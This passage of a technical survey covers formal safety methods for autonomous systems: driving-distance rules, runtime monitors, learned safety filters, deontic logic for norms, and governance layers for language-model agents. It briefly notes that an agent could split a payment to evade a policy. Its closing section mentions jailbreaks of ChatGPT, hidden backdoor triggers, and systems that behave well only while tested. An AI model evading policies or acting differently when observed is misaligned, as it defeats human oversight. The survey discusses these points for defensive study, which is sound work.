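RSS has similar definitions for changing lanes, junctions and pedestrians. The car works out its proper response to each other road user separately. Each response sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. The calculation therefore avoids the multiplication of states that makes shields require so much computation, but only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions carefully. If a car also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, this duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

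### When the brakes are weaker than the model assumes

Suppose the road is slippery and the follower can brake at only 2 m/s². With b = 2, the formula gives a safe distance of 117 metres. A car that still follows at 56.5 metres hits the stationary leader at 15.6 m/s, or 56 km/h. The proof is still correct because it covers only cars that can brake at 4 m/s² or more.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how often real roads could break such assumptions. Intel, which was using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast. Koopman and his colleagues point out that friction limits braking, and that the frictional force is the friction coefficient μ times the force pressing the car onto the road. On a level road, a car can brake at no more than μg, where g is 9.8 m/s². Down a slope at angle θ, the limit is g(μ cos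 θ − sin θ), because the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it downhill. With μ = 0.5, a car can brake at 4.9 m/s² on the level but only 3.9 m/s² down a one-in-ten slope, which is less than the example requires. Bends reduce the limit further because turning uses some of the grip.

Worn or overheated brakes have the same effect, as does water on a brake disc. The limit on the leader's braking is uncertain too. Some owners fit better tyres or brakes, and a leader that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than it could by braking. Even two cars on the same stretch of road may have different grip. In snow, the leader may brake on a cleared tyre track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

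Koopman and colleagues also found a case in which the formula itself gives too small a distance. Suppose the leader is a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², and the follower brakes at 8 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the formula gives 1.25 metres. But the follower gains 3 metres on the lorry during the response time and another 4.5 metres before their speeds match, so it needs 7.5 metres. The formula misses this because it compares only where the two vehicles stop, and the follower still stops behind the lorry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that the leader brakes harder than the follower. An engineer who enters a realistic value for a lorry's weak brakes to shorten the gap violates that assumption. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula.

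Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated the general objection. They say that the parameters trade off how often the assumptions hold against how useful the car is, and that regulators should set the values, which can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. If a designer made no assumption about the leader's brakes and set B to infinity, the car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. A follow-up by the RSS team, *Vision Zero* (2019), also includes the goal of avoiding overly defensive driving that would block traffic.

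Cautious values reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If cars are 5 metres long and all keep the 56.5-metre gap at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,170 cars an hour. With a 117-metre gap, it carries 590. The range is much wider once ice is included. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. The table shows some of their results for when the car in front can brake at 0.7 to 1 g. The last column gives the number of cars per lane, again assuming 5-metre cars.

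| Follower's braking | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 40.5 m | 1,980 |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 100.1 m | 860 |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 338.2 m | 260 |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 695.3 m | 130 |

No operator would accept the distance in the last row on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small regions, such as "flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles an hour" or "icy hill". Each region has its own limits on friction and slope, and its own proof. The software estimates which region the car is in and keeps the corresponding distance. It can also act on what is likely, for example by switching to an ice region before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if no sensor has detected ice.

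This restores most of the traffic flow, but the software may choose the wrong region. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal can look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it separates what engineers can prove from what they can only estimate. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work. Deciding that a road is dry is a grounding problem, like deciding that an aisle is empty, and a mistake can shorten the gap by hundreds of metres.

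### A monitor derived from the proof

A proof about a model applies to the world only while the world behaves like the model, so a program can compare the two as the system runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a method for deriving such a program from the model, together with a proof that the program is correct.

Their models are hybrid, which means that they combine decisions made at separate moments with continuous motion between them. Their running example is another water tank, but this time the level x can take any value from 0 to a maximum m. A controller reads the level and chooses a flow f, and it does so again after at most ε seconds. The model repeats three steps:

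1. The controller chooses any flow f with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.
2. A stopwatch t restarts from zero.
3. The level changes at the rate f for at most ε seconds, and never falls below zero.

The safety proof resembles the one for RSS. If the level is within its limits when a cycle begins, it can rise to at most x + ε(m − x)/ε = m. Every cycle therefore ends within the limits, so the next one starts within them too.

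Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the controller acts every 2 seconds and the level is 7 litres. The model then allows an inflow of up to 1.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 1 litre per second, the level should be 9 litres at the next reading. A reading of 9.4 litres is still below the limit, so a program that checked only the safety rule would not report a problem. But something is adding 0.2 litres per second that the model does not include, and the proof no longer applies to this tank.

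The ModelPlex monitor detects this by comparing consecutive readings. If x₀ is the earlier level and x₁ the later one, it requires

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x₀)/ε, x₁ = x₀ + ft, x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Mitsch and Platzer obtain these conditions by asking whether any run of the model leads from the first reading to the second. Checking this while the tank is running would take too long, because the program would have to search through possible decisions and solve differential equations. They therefore use KeYmaera X, software that constructs and checks proofs, to reduce the question to simple arithmetic in advance. Whenever the arithmetic conditions hold, some run of the model could have produced the change. It is easy to make mistakes when doing the reduction by hand. For example, a programmer who sees that the stopwatch restarts from zero might require t = 0, although by the next reading it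 has been running for up to ε seconds.

Once the monitor detects a mismatch, a fallback controller takes over, as in Simplex. In the tank, it might drain 1 litre per second. With an unexplained inflow of 0.2 litres per second, the volume of water then falls by 0.8 litres per second. If that inflow were 1.5 litres per second, the tank would overflow despite the fallback. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety after a mismatch only if the real system deviates from the model by no more than a known amount.

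Two other monitors check each decision before the valve moves. The controller monitor tests whether the model allows the chosen flow. If the controller asked for 1.8 litres per second at a level of 7 litres, the monitor would discard the command and substitute a safe one. The prediction monitor tests whether the decision would still be safe if the system deviated from the model by up to the known amount. If that amount is 0.2 litres per second, a chosen flow of 1.5 could raise the level to 10.4 litres by the next reading, so the monitor rejects it and accepts at most 1.3. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that, unlike the monitors in Simplex, these come with a correctness proof and check compliance with the whole model as well as the controller's choices.

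The same method works for cars. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a hybrid model of RSS for cars following one another and proves in KeYmaera X that they do not collide. It then uses monitors derived from the model to measure how well the model agrees with a driving simulation.

### What the monitor cannot detect

A monitor can test only the parts of the model that the system is currently using. Suppose the car in the RSS example follows its leader at a steady 20 m/s on a slippery road. Every change in position and speed fits the model, because the follower's braking limit has no effect until it brakes. When the leader stops suddenly, the follower slows at 2 m/s² instead of the assumed 4. The monitor can detect this almost at once, but the gap is already 60 metres too short, and the fallback relies on the same brakes.

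Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a deviation may already have made the system unsafe by the time the model monitor detects it. The prediction monitor is meant to prevent this, but it would have to be designed on the assumption that the brakes may be only half as effective. The car would then need the 117-metre gap all the time. Koopman and colleagues suggest testing the brakes occasionally during the journey, which would reveal worn brakes but not a patch of ice further on.

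The monitor also compares only sensor readings, so it would miss the kneeling picker just as the scanner does. Water levels never match an equation exactly, so the designer has to allow some difference between predicted and measured values. With a tolerance of half a litre, the reading of 9.4 would pass. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state. The monitor has nothing to compare between readings, so a guarantee for those moments again requires a limit on how far the system can depart from the model.

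A monitor that compares readings with the model's predictions cannot detect a mistake in the rule. If the engineer entered a maximum of 10 litres for a tank that overflows at 9, the monitor would find no discrepancy while water ran onto the floor, as long as the gauge kept showing the predicted level.

### Safety filters inside learned models

RSS and ModelPlex both require someone to write the equations of motion. Nobody has usable equations for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, because they would have to cover the soft bag and every sweet inside it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, instead trained a neural network to predict what would happen, using 1,300 recordings of a robot arm handling a bag of Skittles, including 150 in which sweets spilled.

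An encoder compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state for any action the robot might take. Together, the two networks form a world model. A classifier also learned the rule "do not spill" from images that people had labelled where sweets had spilled. It gives each latent state *z* a score ℓ(*z*), which is negative if the state shows a spill.

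A spill may be unavoidable before it is visible, for instance just after the robot has jerked the bag upwards. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compute a safety value,

V(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max V(*z*′)},

where *z*′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all the robot's actions. V is the worst score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V is negative, the model predicts a spill whatever the robot does, so these states correspond to the lost states of the tank. In a simulation with wooden blocks, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

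The resulting safety filter works like a post-posed shield. It replaces the agent's proposed action with the safest known action unless the predicted next state has a V above a small threshold.

Two differences from the tank's algorithm weaken the guarantee. The computation uses the outcome the network predicts, or an average if it predicts several, instead of assuming the worst one. It also cannot check every state, because a latent state can consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Another network therefore has to learn to approximate V by trial and error inside the world model.

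The filter nonetheless performed well where Nakamura and colleagues could compare it with an exact solution. For a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, they tested 250 starting positions from which a perfect controller would stay safe. Using only camera images and the car's heading, the filter kept the car safe for 240 of them. A similar filter with access to the true position and the equations of motion did so for 246. On the real arm, a control program trained to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one Skittle spilled.

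The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags, which were new to it. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects but that the prediction network had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. They say the filter lacks formal assurances, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V can combine, and that it can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict.

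The encoder can also discard details that distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe situation may share one latent state, so the filter makes the same decision in both. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses a different restriction, that training fixes what counts as a failure. Its filter allows the failure to be specified while the robot is in use, through an image of the situation to avoid.

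### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A learned model may predict a harmless outcome for an action that its training data doesn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives towards a hazard that is missing from the training data. When the car enters the hazard in the world model's prediction, the model instantly moves it to a safe place elsewhere. The filter therefore classifies driving into the hazard as safe.

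To prevent this, they train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much the predictions differ. Networks with different starting values tend to make similar predictions for situations in the training data and different ones elsewhere. The filter treats any transition whose predictions differ too much as a failure, so it steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards.

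The test used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. Without a filter, 41% of runs failed. The earlier filter reduced this to 30%, and the new one to 20%. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. The new filter replaced about 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the earlier one.

Seo and colleagues set the limit on disagreement with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They measure disagreement on recordings kept back from training and choose a limit that only a small, specified share of these recordings exceeds. This guarantees that the filter will rarely flag a familiar situation as unfamiliar, as long as new runs resemble the recordings. The method cannot limit the number of unfamiliar hazards the filter misses, because nobody has a representative sample of them. Seo and colleagues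 state that their assurance covers one component and not the safety of the whole system.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car on a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement between the networks stayed low across the patch, and the earlier filters let the car hit an obstacle.

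Cao and Bansal's own filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the next camera image, much as ModelPlex compares a predicted water level with a measured one. It calculates a radius around the next prediction, which grows with recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value it can find within that radius. On the slippery patch the error rose, and the filter steered the car away before it reached the obstacle. But the error appeared only once the car was on the patch, so an obstacle at the patch's near edge would presumably have left little time to react.

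The method also has a proven limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. If the designer aims for 5% and the car makes 1,000 decisions, the true state may still lie outside the region that the filter checked on about 50 of them, or somewhat more. The proof places no limit on how many of those decisions end in a collision.

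## Results in logic: obligations, exceptions and broken rules

The proofs so far concern agents that keep their rules. They are little help in deciding what an agent should do after breaking one, although people often write rules for that situation. For example, a hospital might tell its delivery robot never to enter the ward, but to move slowly if it does. Logicians call the second instruction a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only when the robot has broken the first.

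The law contains many such obligations. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives the example of Article 20 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to correct or withdraw any high-risk AI system they have sold that does not conform to the Act. Under Article 36, one organisation's breach creates a duty for another. If a body that certifies AI systems stops meeting its own obligations, the authority that appointed it must act.

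Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that obligations and prohibitions differ from other constraints because people can break them without contradiction. If the water in the tank rises faster than the environment model's limit, the model is wrong. But if the robot enters the ward, the rule against entering is still correct and in force, so the entry is a violation. The law may also prescribe compensation for a violation. Governatori regards a violation followed by that compensation as legal, though less good than no violation.

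### Obligations and permissions

Deontic logic is the logic of norms. Its basic operator is O, for "it is obligatory that", so O(slow) means that the robot ought to move slowly. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so O(¬in) means that the robot ought not to be in the ward. An action is weakly permitted if there is no obligation to avoid it, whereas a strong permission makes an exception to an obligation that would otherwise apply.

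The oldest system, standard deontic logic, cannot handle the hospital's two instructions. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, explain why with a well-known puzzle about a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. In standard deontic logic, a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, because a white fence is a fence. This contradicts the first rule, and in this logic two contradictory duties make everything obligatory. Similarly, a duty to be in the ward and moving slowly would imply a duty to be in the ward.

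Defeasible deontic logic avoids this problem. Its rules are conditional, and most of them are defeasible, which means that their conclusions hold unless a stronger rule or contrary evidence defeats them. The hospital's instructions might look like this, with an emergency rule added:

| Name | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | past line ⇒ in | Being past the yellow line counts as being in the ward. |
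| c2 | at most 0.5 m/s ⇒ slow | A speed of 0.5 metres per second or less counts as slow. |
| r1 | ⇒ O(¬in) | The robot must stay out of the ward. |
| r2 | in ⇒ O(slow) | If the robot is in the ward, it must move slowly. |
| r3 | alarm ⇒ O(in) | If a patient's heart alarm sounds, the robot must bring the defibrillator in. This rule has priority over r1. |

The first two are constitutive rules, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". They connect the terms in a norm to facts in the environment model. Grounding still depends on the sensors, but the table now shows what they have to establish. If the hospital moves the line, the engineer only has to change c1.

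Suppose the sensors show that the robot is past the line and moving at 1.5 metres per second, and no alarm is sounding. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules and facts, can then reason as follows:

1. By c1, the robot is in the ward.
2. Rule r1 has no conditions and no stronger rule opposes it, so the robot ought not to be in the ward.
3. The prover can derive this duty but cannot derive that the robot is outside, so it records a violation.
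4. The condition of r2 is true, so the robot ought to move slowly.
5. The prover cannot derive that the robot is moving slowly, so it records a second violation.

If the robot slows to 0.4 metres per second, the second violation ends but the first continues. Under the theory, slow entry is better than fast entry, but both are wrong. The theory remains consistent because the obligation to stay out, O(¬in), does not imply that the robot is out, ¬in.

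When the alarm sounds, r3 defeats r1, and the robot has to enter. But r2 still applies, so the robot must crawl towards a patient whose heart has stopped, which the hospital presumably did not intend. Governatori warns of the same mistake in a law that requires companies to destroy personal data they have collected illegally. If the condition is only that the data was collected, companies must also destroy data they were entitled to collect. The remedy is to make the violation part of the condition, so that r2 applies only if the robot is in the ward and ought not to be.

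The opposite mistake is to treat the second duty as an exception, as in "the robot may enter if it moves slowly". Hatschka and colleagues point out that this removes the original prohibition. In the cottage puzzle, a white fence is better than a red one, but having no fence is better than either.

### Two formulas joined by "and"

The most direct translation of the hospital's instructions into temporal logic is

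G ¬in ∧ G(in → slow).

| What the robot does | G ¬in | G(in → slow) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out | true | true | true |
| enters slowly | false | true | false |
| enters fast | false | false | false |

The last column is the same for slow entry and fast entry. Once the robot has entered, the whole specification stays false whatever the robot does next. The second formula is redundant, because a robot that never enters also never enters fast. An algorithm that computes a shield from both formulas therefore produces the same shield as it would from the first alone.

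Suppose a porter pushes the robot into the ward, or the only working lift opens there. The rule is already broken whatever the robot does, so the shield has no allowed action left. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof that a shield can always offer an action does not cover this case. Somebody has to decide separately what the robot does next, which was the purpose of the hospital's second instruction.

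Deleting the first formula would give the shield a rule to enforce inside the ward, but the robot could then move around the ward all day at walking pace.

### "Thou shalt" and "you will"

Governatori's main example adds permissions to the problem. He imagines a privacy law with three sections:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden, except under a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection.
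- Collecting medical information is forbidden, except for those permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the offence of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so its collection of medical information remains illegal.

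Let A stand for collecting personal information. To express this in temporal logic, one might write "always not A" for a prohibition and "eventually A" for a permission, since A is always false exactly when it is not eventually true, just as A is forbidden exactly when it is not permitted in deontic logic. The condition for compensation is that A is forbidden and happens anyway, or G ¬A ∧ A. This can never be true, because G ¬A means that A never happens, whereas a prohibition can still hold when it is broken.

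Governatori therefore defines a special operator for compensation, which is true if A never happens or if the destruction follows A. His formulas still handle permissions incorrectly. He writes "if A is permitted, so is D", where D is collecting medical information, as F A → F D. The company has collected personal information, so F A is true, and the formula treats the illegal collection as permitted. The formulas then accept a company that also collects medical information but reject one that destroys the personal information and never collects medical information, although by Governatori's own analysis the second company weakly complies with the law.

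Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no choice of operator would help. Suppose a temporal formula stood for an obligation and was true of exactly those sequences of events that comply with it. Its negation would then stand for "this is not obligatory", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every sequence complies with it, and the negation would be true of every sequence. But at least one sequence complies with the obligation, so the formula and its negation would both be true of that sequence, which is impossible.

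The proof leaves open a more modest use of temporal logic, which Neufeld and colleagues credit to Alechina, Dastani and Logan. Instead of translating the norms, an engineer can describe the sequences of events that don't break them. For a company without a court order, the privacy law then becomes

G ¬D ∧ G(A → F B),

where B is destroying the personal information unread. This formula gives the right verdict on both companies. It contains no permissions, because the engineer has already worked out when they apply.

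### Which patterns temporal logic can handle

Neufeld and colleagues automate this process. Their program takes every possible combination of the labels that describe a state, such as "in danger" or "carrying wood", and uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to derive the obligations for each. If any obligation is unfulfilled, the program adds a formula that forbids the combination. With 20 labels there are about a million combinations, and each additional label doubles the number, but the program only has to run once, before training.

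Their results for the main patterns are as follows:

| Pattern | Can temporal logic describe compliance? |
|---|---|
| duty under a condition | Yes, as G(condition → duty). |
| exception or strong permission | Yes, by adding "unless the exception applies" to the condition. |
| conflicting duties with priorities | Yes, by suspending the weaker duty while the stronger one applies. |
| constitutive rules | Yes, because the prover applies them in advance. |
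| duties to perform or avoid an action | Only if the state before and after identifies the action. |
| contrary-to-duty obligations | No, except where complying with the second duty is good enough. |

They illustrate the last two rows with a simple computer game in which a merchant crosses a forest, collecting wood and ore to sell. In one version, the merchant may not cut down a tree while carrying wood. The labels describe places and possessions but not actions, so the formula represents cutting as being at a tree and then at a piece of wood. The rule therefore also forbids a merchant carrying wood from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood is already lying on the ground.

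In the other version, the merchant must avoid areas with bandits but, if attacked, must negotiate by handing over its goods. The formula for full compliance forbids every dangerous area, and since every route passes through at least one, the merchant cannot leave home. The formula for weak compliance requires only that the merchant negotiate when attacked. The most profitable route under this formula goes through both dangerous areas, including one that the merchant could have avoided. Neufeld and colleagues prove that, in general, full compliance makes the second duty redundant, and weak compliance makes the first one redundant unless some other norm depends on it.

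The earlier normative supervisor by Neufeld and colleagues, which runs the theorem prover at every step of the game, produced the intended behaviour. The comparison is not fully direct, because the software for computing shields was still under development and they picked the best routes under the temporal formulas by hand. The supervisor also checks only for immediate violations, so it cannot steer the merchant away from a situation in which every option is bad.

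### Ranking the violations

A defender of temporal logic can reply that the problem comes from joining the hospital's two formulas with "and". If the designer keeps them separate, the robot can satisfy both when possible and only the second when it has to enter. This ranks the three cases correctly without a special logic of obligation.

Hatschka and colleagues use ranked violations in answer set programming, a technique in which a solver searches for combinations of statements that satisfy a list of rules. Some rules are weak constraints, which the solver may break, and each of these has a level and a weight. The solver minimises the total weight of the broken constraints at the highest level and uses lower levels only to break ties. With this method, they obtain the intended answers to the fence puzzle, including for a cottage by the sea, where a fence is allowed and need not be white.

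The method is harder to apply to behaviour that extends over time. If the hospital ranks whole formulas, G ¬in is false from the moment the robot enters, so the robot has no reason to leave or to avoid entering again. Counting the steps it spends in the ward would give it a reason. Suppose the ward is 10 metres across, there are ten steps per second, and the robot crosses at either 2 or 0.5 metres per second.

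| What the robot does | Steps in the ward | Fast steps in the ward |
|---|---|---|
| stays out | 0 | 0 |
| crosses slowly | 200 | 0 |
| crosses fast | 50 | 50 |

If staying out ranks higher, as the more basic duty, a robot that must cross the ward will rush, because this cuts its steps there from 200 to 50. If moving slowly ranks higher, the three cases are in the right order, but the robot would spend an hour in the ward rather than take one fast step towards the door. Counting entries instead of steps also gives the right order, but again gives the robot no reason to leave. The hospital could add a third rule, that a robot in the ward must take the nearest exit, which would be another contrary-to-duty obligation. Ranking can therefore express what the hospital wants, but only after somebody has decided what counts as one violation, which the two English sentences do not specify.

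Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method. It works well for duties to do or avoid a particular action, but less well for a duty such as "see to it that the child stays dry", which may require keeping the child indoors when rain is coming. They suggest that combining answer set programming with temporal logic may work better for such cases. Their method also makes every pair of duties comparable, which may not suit some sets of norms.

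Learning agents can also use ranked violations. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) write norms in a temporal logic for finite sequences and train the agent to minimise the penalties for breaking them. They report that this captures contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and time-dependent duties in case studies. But the designer has to find the size of the penalties by trial and error, which makes it difficult to enforce a strict order among norms. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a later paper by the same group, treats each norm as a separate objective and uses an algorithm to set the weights, with a formal guarantee about minimising violations.

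The reply therefore refutes the claim that temporal logic is useless for norms, but the attempt to put a set of norms into a single formula that is either true or false still fails. The search that produced the tank's shield needs such a formula because it divides states into winning and lost. Designers who rank violations need a different computation, which produces an agent that breaks as few norms as it can but, unlike a hard constraint, does not rule out violations.

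Designers can at least check in advance what the agent would do after a violation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a test that forces the agent to break its main duty, then checks whether the contrary-to-duty obligation holds in the resulting state. A check that starts with an obedient agent might never reach this state.

### AgenticRei: duties that follow from permissions

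Software agents in companies are subject to rules with a similar structure. For example, a company might allow an agent to install a program only if the agent then notifies the security chief. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a safety layer for agents built from language models. It intercepts every tool call and every message to another agent, and reduces each to the actor, the action and what the action affects. A separate logic engine then permits or prohibits the action. It also denies any action that no rule covers or for which the check itself fails.

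The rules come in four kinds: permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations. A dispensation releases the agent from an obligation. Joshi and colleagues combine all four in a policy for an agent that makes payments:

- The agent may not make a high-value payment on its own.
- It may do so with a signed approval from the treasury, and this permission has priority over the prohibition.
- Making the payment creates an obligation to file a report with the US financial-crimes authority within 15 days.
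- If the recipient is legally exempt from such reports, a dispensation cancels the obligation.

The priorities are also rules, so an auditor can see which one decided a case and who was entitled to change it. The policy also uses an ontology, a formal classification of the things the rules mention. If the ontology classifies a genetic test result as protected health information, a ban on reading such information automatically covers the test result. This classification serves as a constitutive rule and can fail in the same way. If nobody classifies a new type of record, the ban does not apply to it.

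AgenticRei can enforce a prohibition by blocking the action, such as a forbidden payment, but it cannot make the agent fulfill an obligation, such as filing a report. Instead, it attaches the obligation to the result of the tool call, records a deadline and raises an alert if the agent misses the deadline. The alert acts as a contrary-to-duty obligation, although it is built into the software rather than written in the policy.

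Joshi and colleagues argue that widely used policy languages such as Rego and Cedar cannot express most of this. They concede that a policy writer can imitate an obligation in these languages by adding a rule that checks whether the required event has occurred. They are therefore mainly arguing that a deontic language makes such policies easier to write and audit, and they do not test this with people who write policies.

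Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that implements all four kinds of rule and the priorities. On one computer, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, most of it spent on communication between programs. This is fast enough to check every action. The prototype simulates signature verification, and they were still working on connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents. They do not report how often it stops harmful actions, blocks useful ones or leaves obligations unfulfilled. The prototype also has no model of what later actions may do. Under the payment policy as written, an agent could presumably split one large payment into ten small ones, none of which is high-value.

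### GRACE: permissions derived from reasons

Both AgenticRei and the hospital's theory depend on somebody writing the right rules beforehand. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) consider this unrealistic for an agent with a job as varied as a therapist's. Their design, GRACE, starts with a few moral reasons and adds more as people object to the agent's behaviour.

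It divides the work among three modules. The moral module determines which types of action are permissible, such as "protect this information" or "report this risk". The decision-making module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action of a permissible type that serves its goal. The guard checks this choice and can reject it. An outside moral advisor, which may be a person or a committee, provides corrections.

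The moral module uses a theory by the philosopher John Horty, in which a reason is a default rule that leads from a fact to a type of action. Jahn and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical therapy assistant that starts with two reasons: if information is private, the assistant should protect it, and if the patient expresses a wish, the assistant should follow it. The second reason has priority.

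A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. The assistant cannot call for help without revealing where he is, so it does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because it was foreseeable. GRACE turns this objection into a third reason, "if harm is foreseeable, report it", and ranks it above privacy.

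The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. The reason to report the danger now conflicts with the reason to follow his wish. The earlier correction ranked reporting only above privacy, because privacy was the only competing reason in that case. Neither of the two remaining reasons has priority over the other, so the moral module permits either course and the original agent decides.

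The same theory can settle such ties in other ways. Lisa Dargasz's *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the design, has the agent choose at random, because an agent that did nothing would resemble the donkey in the fable that starves between two equally good bales of hay. Jahn and colleagues prefer to let the agent consider how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether an intervention would work. This uses more information than a random choice, but it leaves what may be a life-and-death decision to the component that the other modules are meant to constrain. The advisor can supply the missing priority only after noticing the conflict.

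GRACE offers a way to combine the two kinds of logic. Jahn and colleagues suggest writing the types of action as temporal logic formulas and, where possible, computing the guard from them as one would a shield. The moral module would work out which duties currently apply, including any that follow from a violation, and the guard would only have to check the corresponding formula. In the hospital, the formula would change from "stay out" to "move slowly and leave" once the robot was in the ward.

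The paper specifies the modules, the information that passes between them and the form of the reasons, but it reports no experiments. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept programs, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They leave measuring reliability, lost performance and how well real advisers can correct the system to future work. They also leave open how the guard would recognise a type of action. In their example, the guard can reject a call to a number that does not belong to an emergency service, but it would be much harder to recognise that a message to a relative discloses the patient's location by mentioning the duck pond.

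## Arguments for and against guarantees for general-purpose agents

The proofs so far concern machines with one job, such as a valve, a car following another car, or an arm lifting a bag. A general-purpose agent might plan a shipping route and also write control software for a pump. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such agents should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that research could plausibly make this possible. Critics doubt that anybody can write the world model and the specification the proposal requires, though few dispute its logic.

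### The proposal

The formal definition of a guaranteed safe AI system has four parts:

- a policy, which gives the probability of each action after any sequence of observations and earlier actions
- a world model, which gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, for each state and action
- a specification, which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model
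- a verifier, which is an algorithm that computes or estimates this score.

The system qualifies if the verifier's result is within a permitted range. For the warehouse robot, the result might be the probability of entering an occupied aisle, and the range might be anything below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set such limits through collective deliberation.

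The world model gives a set of distributions because engineers may not know whether an event will happen or even how likely it is. If they know that a picker enters the aisle in 2% of minutes, one distribution is enough. If they have no idea how often this happens, the model can include every probability from 0 to 100%, and the policy must then be acceptable under all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the second approach for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and readable. They think the world model should list what people might do without predicting what they will do.

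They also rank the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | none, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | learned causal models, which experts compare with their own or audit in full | models proven to follow from physical laws, or rules that hold in every possible world |
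| Specification (0–7) | none, human judges' intuitions, or plain language that an AI interprets | formal rules for limited properties, some with learned or AI-written parts | formal rules for comprehensive safety, or for everything people want |
| Verifier (0–10) | none, or tests of increasing rigour | automated searches for failures, some of which would eventually cover every input | searches with known coverage, proven limits on the probability of failure, or proofs that people can read |

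Only the top three levels of verifier give strong guarantees. The tank's shield reaches those levels with a hand-written rule for one limited property. The filter for bags of sweets uses a trained simulator and a learned classifier, and it has no proof.

A high level of guarantee is not always hard to reach. The rule that an agent never sends a payment command above £100 needs no world model, because it concerns only the agent's output. Checking whether a payment harms somebody does need one, because the harm depends on what happens afterwards.

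People also don't have to follow every proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that is far too long to read. The proof's author therefore doesn't need to be trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI system only on mathematics and computer science to write the proofs, and letting it act only by submitting statements to a proof checker.

### Why testing is not enough for them

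OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example to argue that testers can miss serious failures. In the extreme case, someone could hide a trigger in a model and make the trigger cryptographically hard to find. A capable system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

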